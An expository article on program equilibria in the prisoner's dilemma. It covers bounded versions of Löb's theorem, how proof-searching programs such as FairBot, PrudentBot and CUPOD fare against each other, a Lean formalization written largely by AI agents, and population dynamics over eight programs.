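Let □ₖA be the sentence "A has a proof of at most k symbols", and let A(k) be a statement that mentions the number k. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such statements, which Duclaux and colleagues put in roughly this form:

If PA proves that □ₖA(k) → A(k) for every k above some number, then A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for every sufficiently large k.

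Let A(k) be the statement "FairBot with budget k cooperates with its own copy". If A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, FairBot's search finds it and FairBot cooperates, so A(k) is true. PA can prove this implication for all k at once from FairBot's text. The theorem then implies that a proof of A(k) fits within the budget once k is large enough, so both copies find it and cooperate.

The proof fits within the budget of k symbols because most of it doesn't depend on k. PA first proves a general statement about all large budgets, using a fixed number of symbols, and then applies it to one particular k. Writing k in binary takes about log₂ k digits, so a budget of a trillion symbols adds only 40 digits each time k appears in the proof.

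The argument again uses a sentence that refers to itself. This time the sentence, Ψ(k), is equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then A(k)", where g(k) grows faster than log k but much more slowly than k. The steps are the same as in the unlimited case, but Critch also has to show that the resulting proofs are at most k symbols long.

Whenever PA has a proof of a sentence, it also has to prove that this proof exists, which means checking the proof inside PA, and this check could be much longer than the original proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell assume that it is longer by at most a constant factor. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound for their own version of PA, which allows the length to grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the original. This is enough because the theorem only requires checking proofs whose length is around a power of log k. Ignoring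 constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ falls below k only when k passes about 3 × 10³². That number is so large because the bound is loose, and two FairBots may need a far smaller search limit. The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and Critch, Dennis and Russell list calculating such thresholds among their open problems.

CIMCIC needs slightly more room because turning a proof that CIMCIC and FairBot both cooperate into the proofs they search for adds a fixed number of symbols, c. If the original proof has at most k/2 symbols and k is greater than 2c, the longer proofs still fit within the limit of k symbols. The bounded theorem also holds with k/2 in place of k in its hypothesis, so Critch, Dennis and Russell conclude that CIMCIC and FairBot cooperate for all large k. Both programs are unexploitable at every limit, so they are compatible.

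### Programs with different budgets

Two players who choose their budgets independently will rarely choose the same number. Critch covers this case with a wider class of programs. Let ℓ be the length of the opponent's text and G an increasing function. A program with budget k is G-fair if PA proves the following about it: if there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, then it cooperates. The standard example is a FairBot that searches for proofs of up to k + G(ℓ) symbols.

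Critch proved that if G grows fast enough, any two kinds of G-fair program cooperate whenever both budgets exceed some threshold r. The programs can have entirely different source code, and one budget can be arbitrarily larger than the other.

The allowance for the opponent's length exists because a proof about a program with budget m must include m. If m has more than n digits, a plain FairBot with budget n defects, because no proof within its budget can include m. A program's text contains its budget, so a larger budget makes the text longer and raises the opponent's allowance. Critch's calculation suggests that plain FairBots need this allowance only if one budget is roughly exponential in the other. Budgets of a million and a trillion take 20 and 40 binary digits, which makes little difference to either search.

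Critch presents these pairs as program equilibria, but G-fairness alone doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. The definition requires a program to cooperate in some cases but never requires it to defect. CooperateBot is G-fair if its text includes an unused number k, yet it doesn't form an equilibrium with FairBot. The theorem proves only that the programs cooperate, so whether each pair is an equilibrium has to be checked separately.

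PrudentBot is not G-fair, because a proof that its opponent cooperates is not enough to make it cooperate.

### Proving that a search fails

FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that this search fails if the search is unlimited, but it can if FairBot only considers proofs of up to k symbols. There are finitely many strings of up to k symbols, so a proof can check each one and confirm that none proves that DefectBot cooperates. However, this proof is vastly longer than k symbols, and PrudentBot needs one that fits within its own limit.

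Duclaux and colleagues use a program they call AntiBot to show that such proofs are not always available. When AntiBot plays its own copy, it searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found one, it would cooperate even though a sound theory had proved that it defects, which is impossible. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. So the sentence "AntiBot defects against its copy" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer, and it is true only because the search failed.

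This is Gödel's sentence G with a length limit, except that PA can prove the sentence about AntiBot, given enough space.

AntiBot's example doesn't settle the question for PrudentBot, because AntiBot fails to find a proof of something true, while FairBot, when it plays DefectBot, fails to find a proof of something false. In weaker systems, this can make a large difference to how long a proof is needed to show that the search fails. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes results for resolution, a simple method of proof for propositional logic. If a formula is false in some case, resolution can show that it has no proof of length m using a proof whose length is polynomial in m. If the formula is always true but has no short proof, showing this can require an exponentially long proof.

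### How long is a proof of "no contradiction within n symbols"?

With unlimited searches, proving that FairBot's search fails against DefectBot amounts to proving that PA is consistent. When the search is limited to proofs of length k, proving that it fails takes about as much work as proving that PA has no contradiction within about k symbols, because adding a few lines turns a contradiction in PA into a proof that DefectBot cooperates, and vice versa.

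Let Con(n) be the sentence "PA has no proof of a contradiction within n symbols". According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák 2016), Harvey Friedman proved in 1979 that the length of PA's shortest proof of Con(n) is at least nᵃ for some positive a, and asked whether it is at most polynomial in n. Pudlák later proved that it is. The lower bound improves to about n/(log n)² for proof systems with a rule that lets a proof name an object with a given property and then use the name.

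These bounds don't settle PrudentBot's case. A proof of √n symbols would fit within the budget, but one of 2n or n² symbols would not, though both lengths are polynomial in n. The case depends on whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols, allowing only for small terms such as (log n)². Duclaux and colleagues call this the bounded consistency problem and know of no answer. Because a factor of two matters, the answer may depend on the exact rules for writing proofs.

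### PrudentBot and EBot with a single budget

Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a PrudentBot with limited searches exists. Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that makes both checks in the same proof system and limits each to proofs of at most k symbols. It defects against CooperateBot, as it should. But whether it cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC or its own copy depends on the bounded consistency problem. If a proof that the opponent's search fails fits within k symbols, both programs cooperate. If no such proof fits, PrudentBot defects. The other program then cannot find a proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too.

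The same question arises for EBot, which comes from a 2013 programming tournament on the forum LessWrong. EBot runs its opponent against fixed programs and doesn't search for proofs:

1. It runs the opponent against DefectBot and defects if the opponent cooperates.
2. Otherwise, it runs the opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does.
3. If the opponent defected, EBot runs it against a plain simulator and copies its action.

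EBot cooperates with FairBot because FairBot defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot. To cooperate in return, FairBot has to prove that EBot cooperates, which requires proving that FairBot's own search fails against DefectBot. If that proof is too long for FairBot's search, FairBot defects. EBot still cooperates, because its first two simulations don't show how FairBot acts against EBot.

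| Pair | If the proof of failure fits within k | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot and FairBot | Both cooperate and earn 3 | Both defect and earn 1 |
| PrudentBot and CIMCIC | Both cooperate and earn 3 | Both defect and earn 1 |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | Both cooperate and earn 3 | Both defect and earn 1 |
| FairBot and EBot | Both cooperate and earn 3 | FairBot earns 4 and EBot earns 0 |

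The three pairs with PrudentBot are equilibria if they cooperate, because all the programs in them are unexploitable. FairBot and EBot are not an equilibrium in either case, because TitForTatBot earns 4 against EBot. TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. EBot defects against CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot defects against EBot. EBot still cooperates with TitForTatBot, because TitForTatBot does well enough in EBot's simulations.

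### Does the unlimited theory carry over?

Barasz and colleagues worked with unlimited proof searches in 2014. They wrote that readers could construct limited versions of all their programs, and that "with the right parameters all of our theorems will hold". They gave no proof, noting only that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known. In 2016 Critch also expected the other programs to have limited counterparts, but in 2022 Critch, Dennis and Russell wrote that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to prove this for all of them.

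The 2026 results don't refute the claim, because Duclaux and colleagues tested a slightly different PrudentBot from the 2014 original. The original uses PA+1 for its second check, while theirs uses the same system for both checks. Their version is closer to the PA-only PrudentBot, which defects against its own copy if searches are unlimited. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". This is true in their framework, where every program searches in the same system, but a limited search can use PA+1 as easily as PA.

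PA+1 removes the obstacle because the consistency of PA is one of its axioms. It therefore has a short proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot, whatever FairBot's budget is. As k grows, the only part of this proof that gets longer is the number k itself, so PrudentBot's second check succeeds for every large k, and PA can prove that it does. For these k, PrudentBot follows FairBot's rule, and the two cooperate by the bounded form of Löb's theorem. The same reasoning works when PrudentBot's opponent is CIMCIC or another PrudentBot.

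PrudentBot could instead stay with PA and use a larger budget for the second check. No published work on program games appears to have tested this, and Duclaux and colleagues give all the programs in a match the same budget. But there is a fairly simple argument that it would work. FairBot's run against DefectBot is finite, so it must end in one of two ways:

- If FairBot defects, the record of its run can serve as a proof that it defects.
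- If FairBot cooperates, PA has proved that DefectBot cooperates, which makes PA inconsistent. PA then proves everything, including that FairBot defects.

In both cases, PA can prove that FairBot defects without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot's second check therefore succeeds if its budget is large enough for the whole record. Such a budget is exponentially larger than k, although Pudlák's polynomial bound suggests that some fixed power of k would be enough. The failure of PrudentBot's first search is enough to make it defect against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots can also check each other in this way without needing ever larger budgets.

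Using a stronger theory is the more efficient repair, and it may be the only practical one if the players use different theories. Suppose FairBot searches in PA+1 and PrudentBot makes its second check in PA with a higher length limit. PrudentBot then needs a PA proof that PA+1 has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that theories like PA have no proofs of such statements with length polynomial in k. If he is right, no fixed power of k would be a high enough limit. Pudlák notes that claims of this kind imply P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture in computer science, so his conjecture will be hard to prove.

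Neither a larger search budget nor a move to PA+1 helps FairBot cooperate with EBot. FairBot has to prove that its own search fails, and a larger budget makes that search longer too. If it moved to PA+1, it would have to prove that a search in PA+1 fails. With unlimited searches, FairBot certainly defects while EBot cooperates, because FairBot would have to prove in PA that PA is consistent, which it cannot do.

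### The Lean formalization

Arguments about proof length are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux and colleagues checked theirs with the proof assistant Lean. Their library contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it in about two months, working from definitions and statements that the researchers had designed. Because Lean checks every proof, a reader only has to trust Lean, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that specify things like how to count a proof's symbols. About 96,000 of the lines are for a single result, the bound on how much work it takes to check a proof inside PA.

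The main output is a table of how 12 programs act against each other when they share a budget k. The library settles 69 of the 78 pairs, which include each program paired with itself. It settles some for every k and others only for all sufficiently large k. Lean checks proofs about how the programs would act instead of running them, because even a modest proof search would take far too long.

For each of the other nine pairs, the library proves what happens both if a certain proof fits within the budget and if it doesn't. Four of these pairs involve FairBot and five involve CIMCIC. EBot is the partner in two of them. Another partner is CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every program except CUPOD and recognises CUPOD by searching for a proof that the opponent's text is the same as CUPOD's. Against FairBot this search fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. FairBot could easily prove that CupodTrollBot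 cooperates if CupodTrollBot compared the two texts directly, but instead it has to prove that a search of length k fails.

The library includes separate results for PrudentBot, which is not one of the 12 programs. It omits the ε-grounded FairBot entirely because that program randomises.

### Programs that randomise

The ε-grounded FairBot's results still hold when proof searches are limited, although nobody has checked them in Lean. The four-step proof that it and FairBot cooperate works for all large k with the bounded theorem in place of Löb's. The proof that CIMCIC needs is only a few lines long, so it fits within a modest limit.

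With a suitable threshold, even the PrudentBot that makes both checks in PA with a single budget cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot. It can do so because the proof of how often that FairBot defects against DefectBot is short and doesn't depend on k. This is the only one of PrudentBot's four pairings in Oesterheld's theorem that, with a single budget, doesn't depend on the bounded consistency problem.

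Critch, Dennis and Russell also apply the bounded theorem to a FairBot that randomises. It cooperates with probability q if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and otherwise defects. Two copies with a large budget each cooperate with probability q. If q is 0.9, each player earns 2.8 on average. But both players have to choose the same q. A version with q = 0.9 finds no proof that a version with q = 0.8 cooperates often enough, so it defects. The q = 0.8 version then defects too, and each player earns 1.

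### The cost of running someone else's search

A program that simulates its opponent also has to run the opponent's proof search, and the player who submits the simulating program cannot control how slow that search is. The sample code in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* tries every string in order, using an alphabet of 100 printable characters. There are 10⁴⁰ strings of 20 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer than 20 characters.

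A search can stop as soon as it finds a proof. If it tries shorter strings first, the time it takes depends on the proof's length, not on the budget. The ε-grounded FairBot benefits from this when it plays a FairBot with a large enough budget, because its search then always succeeds. A failed search has to try every string within the budget. EBot runs one every time it plays FairBot, because it first checks what FairBot does against DefectBot. Doubling FairBot's budget squares the number of strings this search has to try.

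Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that the bounded theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two FairBots tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, and so would a simulator running either of them. Critch, Dennis and Russell argue that proof search can be faster than mutual simulation if it starts with the most promising proofs. They conjecture that two FairBots searching this way could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how much the two programs could differ.

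Searching for proofs in a better order doesn't shorten a failed search. FairBot could save time by also looking for proofs that its opponent defects, and defecting as soon as it found one. It would then finish quickly against DefectBot, but this would undermine the argument that it cooperates with its own copy. FairBot would cooperate on finding a proof of cooperation only if it had not already found a proof of defection. To rule out an earlier proof of defection, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction within about k symbols, which is the bounded consistency problem again.

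## Pairs that fail to cooperate

In some pairs, both programs defect or one exploits the other, even when both can search every possible proof. This can happen because the programs have opposite default actions, because one treats the other as a special case, or because one cooperates for a reason that the other's proof system is too weak to establish.

### CUPOD and its default

CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects against it. It defects against a copy of itself, and FairBot exploits it. Critch, Dennis and Russell report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that many readers expect CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot. CUPOD does look more generous, since it never exploits anyone. It defects only after finding a proof that the opponent defects, and by soundness the opponent does.

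CUPOD defects against its copy, and each player earns 1. To see why, let A be the sentence "CUPOD defects against its copy". CUPOD defects if PA proves A, so PA can prove □A → A from CUPOD's text. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves A, and both copies find the proof and defect. If the two programs' texts differ, the two-way Löb argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that they still both defect.

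Against FairBot, both searches fail, and each program falls back on its default:

1. FairBot needs a PA proof that CUPOD cooperates. CUPOD cooperates only if PA has no proof that FairBot defects, so this proof would establish the consistency of PA, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. FairBot therefore defects.
2. CUPOD needs a PA proof that FairBot defects. FairBot defects only if PA has no proof that CUPOD cooperates, so this proof would also establish the consistency of PA. CUPOD's search fails, and it cooperates.

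FairBot earns 4 and CUPOD earns 0. PA+1 proves this outcome, although neither program can prove it in PA. If CUPOD searched in PA+1 instead, it would find a proof that FairBot defects, and would defect too. But a FairBot that also searched in PA+1 would still exploit it.

FairBot earns 4 against CUPOD, the highest possible payoff. In any equilibrium that included CUPOD, the other player would therefore have to earn 4, which would leave CUPOD's player with 0. But that player could get at least 1 by submitting DefectBot, so CUPOD is not part of any program equilibrium.

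### Swapping C and D

Gödel's theorem doesn't determine the outcome when proof searches are limited, because PA can prove that a limited search fails, given a long enough proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured in 2022 that FairBot would still exploit CUPOD, and listed this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues proved it in 2026 for every proof budget k that the two programs share. Their proof relies on the fact that swapping C and D throughout FairBot's text produces CUPOD's text.

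1. FairBot searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with FairBot", and CUPOD searches for a proof of "FairBot defects against CUPOD". Swapping the actions turns one sentence into the other.
2. The same swap turns any proof of one sentence into a proof of the other with the same length. Either both sentences have a proof of at most k symbols or neither does, so the searches succeed or fail together.
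3. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. But FairBot would have found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which contradicts soundness.
4. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

Critch, Dennis and Russell had considered a symmetry argument like this, but noticed that swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker. For example, if the proof system represented C by 0 and D by 1, a sentence about C might have a shorter proof than the matching sentence about D.

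Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap with a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to the language of PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Every symbol counts equally towards a proof's length. They also had to change how sentences refer to programs, because a sentence would normally use a code number for FairBot, which stays the same when the action symbols are swapped. In their system, FairBot and CUPOD share one code number, and an expression containing the action symbols shows which action goes where. Swapping the symbols then turns FairBot's name into CUPOD's.

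The result applies to this particular proof system. In a system that treated C and D differently, only one search might succeed at some budgets. Both programs would then cooperate if FairBot's search succeeded and defect if CUPOD's did.

The argument also shows that no program in this framework can cooperate with its own mirror image, because the two always take opposite actions. CIMCIC's mirror image is DIMDID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own defection implies the opponent's defection. CIMCIC is unexploitable, so it defects and DIMDID cooperates.

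### CUPOD and CIMCIC

With unlimited searches, CIMCIC follows the same rule as FairBot, so it too earns 4 against CUPOD. When searches are limited, swapping the actions doesn't help, because it turns this pair into a different one, FairBot and DIMDID. Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k the outcome depends on two proofs:

| Proof of at most k symbols | CUPOD | CIMCIC | Payoffs (CUPOD, CIMCIC) |
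|---|---|---|---|
| "If CIMCIC cooperates, so does CUPOD" has one | C | C | 3, 3 |
| Only "CIMCIC defects against CUPOD" has one | D | D | 1, 1 |
| Neither sentence has one | C | D | 0, 4 |

CIMCIC and CUPOD can both defect only in a narrow range of cases. CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that CIMCIC defects. A few more lines extend that proof to a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, so does CUPOD", because a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. If the longer proof fitted within k symbols, CIMCIC would find it and cooperate, which would contradict PA's proof that it defects. So both can defect only if CUPOD's proof fits within the budget and the longer proof does not.

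Duclaux and colleagues also show that neither proof can fit within the budget unless the answer to the bounded consistency problem is yes. If the answer is no, CIMCIC exploits CUPOD, as it does when searches are unlimited.

A program can also be less cooperative than its designers expect. Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. They said it was easy to see that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every program. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" is automatically true. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore extends to a proof of the statement DIMCID tries to prove, which makes it defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. The argument doesn't use any facts about the opponent, so it applies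 to every program.

### CUPOD and the ε-grounded FairBot

CUPOD does cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot at every budget if ε is positive, because there is no proof that the ε-grounded FairBot defects for every random draw. Each player earns 3.

CUPOD and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate only because CUPOD doesn't defect unless it finds a proof that its opponent is certain to defect. Oesterheld gave PrudentBot a probability threshold θ so that it could cooperate with simulators, but a similar threshold would have the opposite effect on CUPOD. Suppose ε is 0.1 and CUPOD defected on finding a proof that its opponent defects with probability at least 0.9. If it found a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot does so, CUPOD would defect, and the ε-grounded FairBot would then defect with probability exactly 0.9. The statement that the ε-grounded FairBot defects with probability at least 0.9 is therefore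 true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem it is provable. CUPOD would defect and earn 1.3, while the ε-grounded FairBot would earn 0.9.

Even without a threshold, the pair is not an equilibrium, because the player who submitted the ε-grounded FairBot could earn 4 by switching to FairBot. The table lists CUPOD's payoff first. When searches are unlimited, PrudentBot gets the same result as FairBot, because it also needs a proof that CUPOD cooperates. The single-budget version of PrudentBot always defects against CUPOD for large k, but CUPOD may not be able to prove this within k symbols.

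| CUPOD's opponent | Unlimited searches | Shared large budget k |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| CUPOD | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| CIMCIC | 0, 4 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 or 0, 4 |
| PrudentBot | 0, 4 | 0, 4 or 1, 1 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

Small budgets are also more dangerous for CUPOD than for FairBot, because CUPOD cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, if its budget is too small for it to find any proof.

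### Programs that target other programs

Duclaux and colleagues wrote DupocTrollBot to test FairBot against a hostile opponent. DupocTrollBot cooperates with every program except one whose text is exactly FairBot's. FairBot finds no proof that DupocTrollBot cooperates with it, so FairBot also defects and each player earns 1. This is not an equilibrium, since FairBot's player could earn 4 by submitting DefectBot, with which DupocTrollBot cooperates.

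Someone could write a program like this against any program X. X would earn at most 1 against it, while a defecting program with any other text would earn 4. Barasz and colleagues use this example to show that no program can earn the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

Also, no program is compatible with every program that cooperates with its own copies in equilibrium. Two CliqueBots with different texts both cooperate with their own copies in equilibrium, but no program can match both texts.

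A program can single out particular opponents for defection without comparing source code. Modal agents respond only to what is provable about their opponents' behaviour, but Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents act differently against some modal agent, a third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other. They don't give a proof, but there is a short one. Suppose X cooperates with W and Y defects against W. Let Z cooperate if it finds a proof in PA+n that its opponent cooperates with W. If n is large enough, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W, so Z cooperates with X. PA+n is sound, so it doesn't prove that Y cooperates with W, and Z defects against Y. If Z instead searches for a proof that its opponent defects against W, it cooperates with Y and defects against X.

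FairBot and PrudentBot, for example, act differently against CooperateBot. Depending on which behaviour the opponent rewards, either program can do better:

| Opponent's rule | FairBot earns | PrudentBot earns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if PA proves that the other program cooperates with CooperateBot | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate if PA+2 proves that the other program defects against CooperateBot | 1 | 4 |

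PrudentBot earns 4 in the second row because its opponent also cooperates with DefectBot, and so fails PrudentBot's second check.

Both opponents in the table are exploitable, but a program can defect against PrudentBot without being exploitable. Suppose a program cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with both the program and CooperateBot. We can call this program the protective FairBot, since it defects against programs that exploit CooperateBot. It is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot.

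PA can prove that FairBot, CIMCIC, the ε-grounded FairBot and the protective FairBot itself all cooperate with CooperateBot. The protective FairBot therefore follows FairBot's rule against each of them, and the earlier arguments show that both programs cooperate. These opponents include its own copies and three of the four programs in Oesterheld's theorem (if ε is at most 2/3). But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the protective FairBot defects against PrudentBot, which then finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Each player earns 1, although both programs are unexploitable, cooperate with their own copies and use sound proof systems.

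### Programs that cooperate too slowly

Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, numbered by K, to show that any one modal agent can predict only so much about its opponents. WaitFairBot with number K cooperates if both of these conditions hold:

- PA+K is consistent.
- PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot.

The consistency condition is true for every K, so it never stops WaitFairBot from cooperating. But it makes WaitFairBot's cooperation harder to prove, because any proof must establish that PA+K is consistent, which PA+K itself cannot prove. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

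The paper's footnote outlines the proof, which uses the table of stages described earlier. The consistency condition is false at every stage up to K, so WaitFairBot looks just like DefectBot at those stages. If K is large enough, the other agent's action has already settled at defection by stage K, and WaitFairBot finds no proof that the agent cooperates.

When K is 0, PA+K is just PA. The sentence "WaitFairBot cooperates with its opponent" implies that PA is consistent, so PA cannot prove the sentence. FairBot needs a PA proof of that sentence to cooperate, so it defects. WaitFairBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it defects too.

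But the same thing happens when WaitFairBot meets its own copy. PA then proves

A ↔ (¬□⊥ ∧ □A).

If PA proved A, it would also prove ¬□⊥, its own consistency. PA can't prove that, so it doesn't prove A, the search fails, and both copies defect. The same argument works for every K, with PA+K in place of PA. As printed, then, WaitFairBot doesn't give players another way to cooperate that excludes FairBot. Two copies earn 1 each, and either player could earn 3 by submitting CooperateBot instead.

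WaitFairBot does cooperate with a FairBot that uses a stronger proof system. If K is 0, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 can assume that PA is consistent, and the two-way Löb argument then shows that both programs cooperate. Both are also unexploitable, so they are compatible.

WaitFairBot cooperates with its own copies if it is changed to search for its proof in PA+1 while still requiring PA to be consistent. Let U be the sentence "if PA is consistent, the program cooperates with its copy". The program's cooperation is provable in PA+1 exactly when PA proves U, so PA can prove □U → U from the program's text. By Löb's theorem, PA proves U, and since PA is consistent, the copies cooperate. The program is unexploitable, so two copies form an equilibrium. But PA still cannot prove that the program cooperates, so the program and the ordinary FairBot defect against each other. FairBot's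 player could switch to PA+1, but another player could then use a version that requires PA+1 to be consistent and searches in PA+2, and the two programs would again defect against each other.

### What these failures have in common

When proof searches are unlimited, FairBot and another program both cooperate exactly when PA proves that if there is a proof that FairBot cooperates, then the other program cooperates. If PA proves this conditional, the two-way Löb argument shows that both programs cooperate. Conversely, if both cooperate, FairBot has found a proof that the other program cooperates, so PA also proves the conditional. This is Critch's G-fairness condition without the budgets.

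DupocTrollBot doesn't meet the condition because it defects against FairBot whether or not there is such a proof. CUPOD and WaitFairBot with K = 0 would cooperate if there were one, but only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Cooperation with FairBot therefore depends on whether FairBot's proof system can show that the other program responds to cooperation, not on how generous that program looks. PrudentBot and the protective FairBot fail to cooperate with each other because the further conditions they place on their opponents conflict.

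Barasz and colleagues reply that one shouldn't expect programs like TrollBot to arise naturally. TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The payoffs give their claim some support. DupocTrollBot's player earns 1 against FairBot but would have earned 3 with CooperateBot, so a player who submits one program and cares only about its payoff has no reason to target FairBot.

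Other rules can make targeting worthwhile. In the interview with Oesterheld, Filan described a tournament in which each entrant could submit up to three short programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit one program meant to win and two helpers that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else's programs. Many entries also based their move on the opponent's text, for instance by cooperating if it contained a string that announced cooperation. Oesterheld recalled that the winner of an earlier tournament contained the words other programs looked for but defected anyway.

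It's also hard to define targeting in a way that excludes TrollBot. Filan and Oesterheld discussed a similar problem in decision theory, where one can make any method of choosing look bad by inventing a situation that punishes whoever uses it. A common response is to consider only situations where the outcome depends on behaviour, but Oesterheld doubted that this was enough. TrollBot supports that doubt, since it responds only to what is provable about its opponent's behaviour.

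The reply is least convincing for programs that follow a simple principle. CUPOD isn't contrived, and the best reason not to expect players to choose it is that it belongs to no equilibrium. That reason doesn't apply to the protective FairBot, which forms an equilibrium with its own copies. A player might choose it simply because they think exploiting CooperateBot is wrong, without considering PrudentBot.

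## Several programs in one population

If many players submit programs and the programs meet at random, a program's payoff depends on how common each kind of opponent is. A program that does not form an equilibrium on its own may survive in a mixture if the programs that exploit it do badly against the other programs. Two programs that cooperate with each other may also disappear because a third exploits one of them.

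Duclaux and colleagues studied such populations using a list of eight programs. Six of them have appeared already: CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot, CUPOD, EBot and TitForTatBot, which copies what the opponent does against CooperateBot. The other two also base their action on how the opponent treats the constant programs:

- DBot runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

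The programs that search for proofs share one large budget k. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean how each pair acts, except for FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot, which depend on the open question about proof lengths. Their main analysis assumes that the proofs FairBot needs don't fit within k. Under that assumption, FairBot defects against DBot and EBot and earns 4, while they cooperate and earn 0.

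FairBot and its own copy are the only compatible pair on the list, because every other program that ever cooperates is exploitable. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, but neither pair is an equilibrium. The study therefore shows whether such pairs can last in a mixed population.

### The equilibria

Duclaux and colleagues calculated all the equilibria of the game in which both players choose from the eight programs, possibly at random. There are infinitely many, but each is a blend of some of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three groups.

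| Group | Mixtures a player can use | Probability that both cooperate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | FairBot alone | 1 | 3 |
| | 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 FairBot | 1 | 3 |
| | 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 FairBot | 1 | 3 |
| | 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 FairBot | 1 | 3 |
| Partial cooperation | 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 2.5 |
| Full defection | DefectBot alone | 0 | 1 |
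| | 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 0 | 1 |

Each mixture in a group is in equilibrium with every mixture in that group, so the first group contains 4 × 4 = 16 extreme equilibria, the second contains one and the third contains 2 × 2 = 4.

The fractions in the first group can be checked by hand from what each program earns against the three cooperators.

| Program | Against CooperateBot | Against FairBot | Against TitForTatBot |
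|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, FairBot or TitForTatBot | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| OBot | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| DBot or EBot | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CUPOD | 3 | 0 | 3 |

DefectBot limits the share that CooperateBot can have. DefectBot's average payoff against a mixture of CooperateBot and FairBot, calculated earlier, exceeds 3 if CooperateBot's share is above 2/3. Replacing some of the FairBots with TitForTatBots doesn't change this limit, because DefectBot earns 1 against either.

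Cooperators score 3 against each other, while OBot scores 4 against TitForTatBot, 1 against FairBot and 3 against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot can therefore be at most twice as common as FairBot before OBot outscores the cooperators on average.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, CooperateBot makes up at most two thirds of the mixture and FairBot makes up at least a third of the rest, so FairBot's share is at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria.

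In the partially cooperative equilibrium, EBot exploits CooperateBot, OBot exploits EBot, and OBot and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. Each program earns 2.5 on average. A few FairBots entering this population would also earn 2.5 against its members. But FairBot would spread, because FairBots would earn 3 against each other, while the existing members would average only about 1.8 against FairBot.

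FairBot can also spread through a population of DefectBots. It earns 1 against a DefectBot, the same as DefectBots earn against each other, and 3 against another FairBot.

### Which equilibrium a population reaches

To find out where populations end up, Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a standard model in which programs that earn more than average become more common. If a program has share x, the share changes at the rate

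x × (the program's payoff − the population's average payoff).

All 1,000 populations that started with random shares of the eight programs reached full cooperation. With 95% confidence, the chance of reaching full cooperation from a random start is at least 99.6%.

In 955 runs, CooperateBot, FairBot and TitForTatBot all survived. Only FairBot and TitForTatBot survived in 30 runs, only FairBot in 8, and only CooperateBot and FairBot in 7. A program counted as surviving if its final share was at least one in a million, so some survivors may have been very rare. FairBot's final share ranged from 15% to 100%.

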